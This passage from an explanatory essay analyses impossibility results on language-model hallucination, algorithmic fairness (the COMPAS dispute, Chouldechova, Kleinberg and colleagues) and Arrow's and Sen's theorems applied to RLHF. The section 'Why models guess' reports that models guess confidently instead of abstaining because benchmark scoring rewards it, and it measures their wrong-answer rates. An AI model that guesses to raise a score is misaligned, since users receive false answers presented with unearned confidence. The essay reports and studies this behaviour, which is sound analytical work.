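training examples. The model then meets the target with probability at least 1 − *ε*. For 26 letters and a space, a ten-character limit and a 1% error rate, this comes to about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples. With a limit of 20 characters, it is about 1.7 × 10³⁴. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about the structure of language.

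The theorem shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see, because that argument applies equally to a model that is wrong once in a billion questions. If a chatbot often invents references, the cause must lie in its data, its training or its computing limits. The theorem does not show that developers can eliminate hallucination in practice, and Suzuki and colleagues do not claim it does.

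A small probability of error is also less reassuring when an attacker searches for questions that a model gets wrong, because the attacker is not drawing questions from the distribution in the theorem. Even a rare error may be unacceptable if it could kill people. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the application determines whether such errors are negligible.

### Facts that appear once

The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala needed no hostile world for their 2024 result. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, explain that, apart from terms that become negligible with enough data, the bound is:

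hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − miscalibration

To see why facts seen once matter, suppose that 20% of the statements in a large training set give the birthday of a person whom no other statement mentions. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest don't mention the person it was about. Nearly the same is true of a new statement from the same source, so about 20% of new statements will be about people missing from the training set. This method of estimating what a sample has missed also comes from Turing.

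In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which pushes it to imitate its source. If it does this well, about 20% of its statements will be about the birthdays of people it has no data on. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

A condition called *calibration* prevents the model from avoiding these statements. If we group statements by the probability the model assigns them, a calibrated model gives each group the same total probability as the source does. This differs from the calibration of risk scores, which compares predictions with outcomes.

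A later version of the bound also covers models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. With 100 million examples about birthdays, 20 million of which have a question that is answered only once, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − *δ*, or about 18% if the model is perfectly calibrated. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts about 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper also shows that an efficient method can produce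 a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the larger case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why *δ* should be small after pretraining. If the model gave its more probable statements too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. Training that has reached a local optimum will already have made that adjustment.

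### Which errors to expect

Birthdays are a special case of a more general result. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn a language model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or invalid. If there are *E* possible false statements, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. They test it on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

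rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of valid statements.

Most of the proof concerns valid statements that the classifier wrongly rejects because the model gives them a low probability. Calibration requires the model to give its low-probability statements as much total probability as the source does. But each gets at most 1/*E*, and false statements far outnumber valid ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

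The result helps predict which mistakes a pretrained model will make. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the data, so a model can tell good spelling from bad and rarely makes errors. Country capitals are arbitrary, but they appear many times, so a model can learn them too. Some errors occur because the model cannot represent the pattern. A trigram model, an older type that chooses each word based only on the previous two, cannot tell whether "out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came earlier in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

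This argument has a much stronger bridge premise than the diagonal argument. It concerns the distribution of text that the model learned from, and developers can measure its main quantities, at least in controlled settings. Experiments could also have shown that the theory was a poor guide to real models, by finding that hallucination did not rise with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, or that making a model less calibrated never reduced hallucination.

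Miao and Kearns tested both predictions. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films, varying how often each fact appeared, and had each model generate 10,000 new statements. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed well below that share, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

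They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%. In language models fine-tuned on short biographies, the same method significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight set-ups. The size of these effects varied with the model and the data, so the experiments support the direction of the relationship better than any precise formula.

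The bound applies to a model that imitates its training text, but developers can change how the model behaves. A program that looks up birthdays in a table and replies "I don't know" when one is missing makes no errors. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, since it never produces the new birthdays that its source would, but users would not mind. *Post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make a model behave more like this program. As Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2026, "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's online summary of the research, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that models can abstain when uncertain.

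### What abstention costs

A model that always abstains is useless, so it matters how many questions a model must decline to answer to avoid errors. Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* that for some sets of questions with definite answers, no computable system that always replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" can answer every question without error. Panigrahy and Sharan's Gödel program raises a question of this kind. A system that never errs must abstain on it, although anyone could find the answer by running the program.

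Imamura's main example is mathematical proof. No computable system can reply "yes" to every statement ordinary arithmetic proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on the rest. A system allowed to search forever could do this by looking for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but it would never reply when neither exists. Presburger arithmetic, which has no multiplication, is an exception because a program can answer every question in it.

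This is a worst-case result about formal questions, and Imamura notes that it does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. A model that abstains when asked for a birthday it has not seen leaves the question unanswered because it lacks data, not because the answer is uncomputable.

Bowen Xu argues that abstention fails for a different reason. He accepts that developers can largely prevent hallucination when future questions resemble the training data, as in the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues. But he thinks an intelligent system must operate in an "open world", where new tasks keep appearing and the future may not resemble the past. Such a system has to generalise, and some of its generalisations will be wrong. Replying "I don't know" to everything outside the training data would avoid these errors, but it would also prevent the system from answering questions it should be able to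 work out, such as 1 × 2 when it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*.

He is right that no finite experience guarantees correct answers in every possible future. This is the philosophical problem of induction and, as he says, it applies equally to people. A system's judgement about when to abstain is also a generalisation, so it too can fail in new situations, and he makes the same point about separate programs that detect hallucinations. But the argument shows only that a system that generalises cannot be guaranteed never to be wrong. It sets no lower limit on the error rate, so it is compatible with a system that errs far less often than any human expert.

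Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model for a reason that hallucination can't be eliminated. He treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. He lists four properties of an ideal answer: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the answer carries no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. He proves that when the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their reports produces an answer with all four properties.

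The title is stronger than the result. In the current version, Karpowicz calls the limit "a conditional one" and says the obstacle disappears without such competition. He also gives two related results, one for parts that report probabilities and one for transformers, each with its own definition of excess confidence. None of these results shows that the model's answer is false.

The weak point in Karpowicz's proof is the step from excess confidence to hallucination. A transformer adds up the scores that its parts give to each possible next word. If two parts each favour one word over another by odds of 4 to 1, the combined scores favour it by 16 to 1, which is more confident than either part alone. But 16 to 1 is correct if the two parts have independent evidence and the words were equally likely beforehand. Karpowicz acknowledges that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer.

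Karpowicz's own example also suggests how a model could avoid hallucinating. A user asks how trade talks ended, and the model has information about the talks but not their outcome. It could reply that the two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it does not know the outcome. Karpowicz objects that the user may find this reply irritating and unsatisfying, which may be a commercial problem, but the reply contains no hallucination.

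### Why models guess

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues explained why models that can abstain don't do so more often, using an argument that does not depend on their bound. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" has none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods.

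In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential tests, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) if it answers. It should therefore answer only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% when *L* is 1 and 75% when *L* is 3.

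This explanation rests on incentives, which developers could change at any time. It also accounts better for why hallucination persists than for how much of it scoring causes, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Measured rates in 2026

Kalai and colleagues also measured how often models guess on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 difficult factual questions, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician was vice president. In February 2026 they queried four leading models from 2025, and they ran the same test on two smaller ones. They also tried a simple remedy on the leading models, having each one answer twice, check whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The table gives rounded percentages, and those for the leading models are calculated from the published scores.

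| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 21 | 77 | 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 21 | 63 | Not tested | Not tested |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The check reduced wrong answers for all four leading models by a third to two-thirds, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

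The models were also overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering.

Language models became more accurate during 2026 but continued to guess. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis. That was a record at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was close to 90%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to well over a third of all questions. The website calls this outcome "structurally inevitable" and cites the 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues, but they argue that hallucination is not an inherent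 defect of language models.

All these figures come from tests built around obscure facts, so they are much higher than the error rates people would see in everyday use. They also vary too much between models to reflect a fixed mathematical limit. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers ranges from 21% to 77% among models from the same company.

Evidence also suggests that models often contain the information they would need to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten openly available models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, questions that had no definite answer or came with a text lacking the information needed. They then compared each model's scores for words that begin an answer with its scores for words that begin an abstention. On average, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41%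 for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining but were often too weak to reverse the choice. A small additional network that used the activity of these components as input was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at this choice than the models' own scores. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so at least some of these errors can be avoided without giving up more answers.

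## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

Theorems about fairness fit real systems more closely than the results on halting or hallucination do, because they concern quantities that anyone with the right records can count. They became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that courts across the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS produces a risk score from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, work and housing but does not ask about race.

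### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. The reporters treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending (ProPublica, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
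| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a higher-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, as the last row shows. Other researchers found that the score was also calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

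ProPublica looked at the scores given to people who did and did not reoffend, while Northpointe measured how often people with a given score reoffended.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's reporters had made a mistake in building the two-year data, which left in too many people who reoffended. The base rates and precision in the table are therefore too high. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

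### Why the error rates differ

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when base rates differ between groups, equal precision leads to unequal error rates. The proof only requires counting within a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is precision.

1. The number of people who reoffend is *pN*, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them.
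2. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them, and it differs whenever the base rates do. Suppose a tool catches 80% of reoffenders in each of two groups, and 80% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend:

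| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags (precision 80%) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is four times as likely to flag a person in group A who will not reoffend as a person in group B who will not reoffend. The designer can equalize these false positive rates only by letting the precision or the false negative rates differ between the groups, unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

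The same formula shows that different base rates account for most, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS. Across all the defendants in ProPublica's data, precision was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If COMPAS had achieved those figures for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

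### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a fraction *v* of the people with score *v* reoffend.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
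- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No score meets all three unless the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate *p*, so

*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

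The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions, although it is useless for telling people apart.

Conflicts of this kind were known long before COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that no test could meet all of them at once.

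If developers do nothing about fairness, their model will usually come close to meeting the criterion Northpointe defended, calibration within each group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings, training a model only for accuracy makes it approximately calibrated in this way. The closer such a model comes to the best possible accuracy, the more it violates the criteria that compare error rates or average scores.

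### Why the theorem applies to real systems

The bridge premise for these theorems is only that two groups have different base rates, the outcome is yes-or-no, and the prediction method makes mistakes. Anyone with the data can check these conditions. The proofs do not depend on how the method works, so they apply to a trained network as well as a questionnaire, without idealising memory or running time.

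Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result also holds for "a system of human decision-makers". A judge who decides which defendants are dangerous has a false positive rate and a precision for each group, just as COMPAS does, so replacing the algorithm with a judge would not remove the conflict. It might only make the conflict harder to see, because judges rarely record their predictions as numbers.

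The fairness theorem also applies more directly to real cases than the diagonal argument about hallucination, which shows only that for every model there is some possible world in which it fails. The fairness theorem holds in every world where base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, as was the case in Broward County.

The bridge premise relies on ProPublica's data, which record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ by more than the true rates of offending. The theorem still applies to predictions of arrest, but whether it applies to predictions of crime depends on base rates that nobody can observe directly.

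### From a conflict between criteria to "fair AI is impossible"

Some scholars have drawn much broader conclusions. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) quotes several, including the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's statement that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program." Her claim follows from the theorems only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria, and Hedden argues that it does not.

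His argument uses an imaginary case in which each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. An algorithm reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in, so it seems perfectly fair. Suppose the coins happen to fall out as follows, with each type landing heads exactly as often as its label implies:

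| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score when the coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50 and therefore harder to predict. Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. If he is right, the theorems show that one plausible requirement of fairness conflicts with several criteria that are not necessary for it.

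Hedden accepts that the rooms are unlike races or genders, which have a history of oppression and influence people's features. Critics think this difference matters more than he allows. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They distinguish predictions that use information about one individual, such as the label on that person's coin, from predictions that rely on how similar people behaved. COMPAS and nearly all machine learning make the second kind of prediction. A defendant may reasonably object to bearing the consequences of other people's behaviour, and the four authors argue that fairness may still require criteria such as equal error rates for these predictions.

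Other critics doubt that calibration should have special status. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and sees no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Calibration is also compatible with obvious discrimination. If a bank studied each white applicant's finances but gave every black applicant the average score for black applicants, its scores would be calibrated within both groups. Hedden agrees that calibration is not enough for fairness, and suggests that a fair algorithm may also have to ignore group membership.

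But those two requirements can also conflict. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, and people know only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30% of the time. A calibrated score then has to depend on the room. In such a case, Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

The coin example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but not that they are harmless in a courtroom. Hedden allows that they may be evidence of unfairness. How much they matter depends on what the court does with the score. Suppose a judge adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone whom COMPAS rates as higher risk. By a formula of Chouldechova's, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve longer on average than white defendants who do not reoffend, by 12 months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's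 figures, that is about two and a half months. If the court instead offered people rated as higher risk help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive would benefit the defendant.

The theorems therefore support the conclusion that when base rates differ, whoever designs or buys an imperfect tool has to decide which disparities to accept, but not the broader claim that fair AI is impossible. Which disparities to accept is a moral and political decision that the mathematics does not settle. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that practitioners must choose their trade-offs explicitly and in light of the context.

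### How close a system can get

The theorems rule out meeting all the criteria exactly, but people rarely need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How much this restricts scores in practice depends on how close counts as "nearly".

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many combinations of error rates can satisfy several fairness criteria at once if small differences between groups are allowed. Their simplest case requires two groups to have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, their accuracy differs by the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between those two rates.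 Allowing each of the three measures to differ between groups by 5 percentage points can make up for this difference if it is no more than 10 points. With a base-rate gap of 20 points, this works whenever the false positive and false negative rates are within 50 points of each other, which covers three-quarters of all possible pairs of rates.

Precision is harder to equalise than accuracy, so Bell and colleagues studied it using real data on students, borrowers, patients and US residents. They considered 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups. For each, they searched for a selection of people, such as the 10% to receive extra tutoring, that kept false positive rates, false negative rates and precision nearly equal without any loss of precision. They found such a selection, for at least one size, in 29 of the 32 cases. Allowing a 5% margin in the equality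 requirements was generally enough when base rates differed by up to 10 percentage points, and sometimes when they differed by 20.

But the search used the true outcomes, which a real tool would not have. It showed that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to find them.

A similar calculation for base rates like those in the COMPAS data illustrates how narrowing the gaps between groups can mean missing more reoffenders. Suppose precision is 66% in the group with a base rate of 51%, and 61% in the group with a base rate of 39%. If the tool catches 50% of reoffenders in the first group and 55% in the second, the false positive rates are about 27% and 22%. Every gap is then at most 5 points, but the tool misses about half of all reoffenders, whereas COMPAS missed only 28% of black reoffenders. These numbers are consistent with the formula, but that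 does not guarantee that anyone could build a tool that achieves them.

Better prediction reduces the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

The left side is a weighted sum of differences between the groups. Imbalance is the difference in scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference in outcomes among people with the same score. On the right, the mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 0 or 1. The last factor is one group's share of the people who have the outcome, minus its share of those who do not. The criteria can all hold if either factor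 on the right is zero, and these two cases are the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

Halving the mean squared error therefore halves the total on the left. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many methods for making models fairer mostly moved unfairness between forms. The total is an incomplete measure of unfairness because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Elzayn and Goldin also describe a case with a numerical outcome in which an imperfect predictor is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ. The theorem for yes-or-no outcomes therefore does not automatically extend to predictions of quantities such as income.

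Another way to avoid the conflict is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers settings such as tax audits, where people decide whether to comply partly based on how the system will treat them. The proposed design first adds randomness to the decisions until the error rates are equal across groups. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups comply at the same rate, and because the base rates are now equal, precision is equal too.

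This does not contradict the theorem, which takes base rates as given. But it may mean that two people who receive the same decision face different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this with income-based fines, which some legal systems accept, but race-based fines would be much harder to defend.

### Fairness checklists

In May 2026, Matsui Smola and Smola announced a more general impossibility result, that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. They represent each criterion as a comparison of the two groups' averages on some function of people's features, such as the share of each group that the model selects. They prove that if the groups' features are distributed differently, a model that meets every criterion on a finite list will fail some other criterion, even when the base rates are equal.

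The proof is short because the missing test is one that measures whatever difference between the groups remains. This makes the theorem hard to dispute but limits what it shows about fairness. Its bridge premise is that every statistical difference between the groups is unfair, even one that has nothing to do with the decision. If men and women applying for a loan differ only in average height, some test will detect that difference, but a lender that ignores height has not treated either group unfairly.

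The theorem is more useful as a warning to auditors that passing a set of tests gives little information about differences the tests do not measure. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, the largest difference a well-chosen set of tests can miss shrinks as the set grows.

### General-purpose language models

COMPAS predicts one outcome for one kind of person. A language model may screen job applications, draft emails and answer medical questions on the same day. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that existing definitions of fairness either do not make sense for such a system or are infeasible to meet. They give several reasons:

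- Developers cannot keep a model unaware of gender or nationality, because ordinary text is full of clues. Models can guess people's age, location and gender from their Reddit posts.
- Each use has its own population and its own sensitive attributes. Gender should not affect a loan decision, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so deleting the information everywhere would do harm.
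- Some definitions of fairness ask whether a search engine sends a fair share of visitors to each website. They lose their point when a chatbot answers the question itself and sends visitors to none.
- Combining fair components does not guarantee a fair system.

An example illustrates the last of these. Job applicants take two tests, and half of the men and half of the women pass each one. The same men pass both tests, but the women who pass one fail the other. An employer who requires applicants to pass both will accept half of the men and none of the women.

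These are good reasons to distrust any claim that a language model is fair in general, but they are not a theorem, despite the paper's title. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their claims "were not developed mathematically". They also write that several criteria cannot be met together in practice "even to an approximation", which is hard to reconcile with what Bell and colleagues found for moderate differences in base rates.

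The argument by Anthis and colleagues is strongest against a guarantee that covers every use at once. It leaves open whether a model can meet a chosen criterion in one use, and they recommend evaluations designed for specific contexts. For example, a company that uses a language model to shortlist applicants for one type of job has a defined group of applicants and a yes-or-no decision. It can compare selection rates for men and women, and if it later learns how well people performed, it can estimate error rates too. The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues then apply to the shortlist as they do to COMPAS. Many other uses, such as drafting an email, have no correct answer to compare with the output, so error rates and calibration are undefined.

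## Arrow's theorem and the aggregation of human preferences

A designer who chooses between fairness criteria by asking people what they want has to combine conflicting answers, and there are also impossibility theorems about doing that. These theorems belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

### Arrow's five conditions

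Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that takes everyone's ranking of some options and produces one collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list what he required of it:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Ordering:** the collective ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
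- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, not on where anyone puts C.
- **No dictator:** there is no single person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting between pairs fails on ordering. Suppose three raters rank three answers from a chatbot:

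| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Of three raters, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, although each rater's own preferences are consistent.

One proof of the theorem relies on the same pattern. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking always follows any preference its members share. By unanimity, everyone together is decisive. Split any decisive group into two parts, X and Y. Let X rank the options as rater 1 does, Y as rater 2 does, and everyone else as rater 3 does. X and Y both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it matches X's preference against everyone else's. If not, transitivity puts B above A, which matches Y's preference against everyone else's. By IIA, this result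 holds wherever people rank the third option, and a short further argument extends it to all pairs. So either X or Y is decisive. Repeated splitting ends with a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and the rule is not a dictatorship, then in some situation a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Two raters give an answer 6, and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0 instead, the third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4. If developers used the median, the result would be 6 either way, so the rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

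### Mishra's claim about human feedback

A common way to train chatbots on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices.
3. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

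The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))), where *r* is the score. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. The score does not depend on who is judging, so this step combines all the raters' preferences into one reward function.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and concluded that no unique voting rule lets developers align AI democratically. Mishra's further conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", rests on a theorem that Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Sen's theorem drops Arrow's requirements of transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It shows that no rule can guarantee both unanimity and minimal liberty for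 every combination of preferences. Minimal liberty means that at least two people each have one private matter that their own preference settles.

Sen's example has one copy of a scandalous novel and two people, a prude and a libertine. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each person decides whether to read it themselves, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" beats "nobody reads it". Yet both prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, which completes a cycle.

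Mishra adapts Sen's example to a chatbot's statements about a political party, but changes one of the rankings. With that change, one of the three statements satisfies every condition, so there is no contradiction. Sen's theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. It shows that some combinations of preferences lead to a conflict, and those combinations involve people who care about what others read. If users care only about their own conversations, a chatbot can follow each user's private wishes without going against any unanimous preference. If they also care about other people's conversations, respecting privacy may occasionally produce a result that everyone likes less than an available alternative, which many people would accept for the sake of privacy.

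The conclusion from Arrow's theorem is partly right, because developers do have to choose a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters and three options for which three well-known voting methods each choose a different winner. Mishra sensibly recommends that developers disclose the rule they choose. But all three methods count every voter equally, so their disagreement does not show that a democratic method is impossible. Arrow's theorem supports that conclusion only with the bridge premise that an acceptable method must meet all five of his conditions, including independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

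### The condition that preference learning breaks

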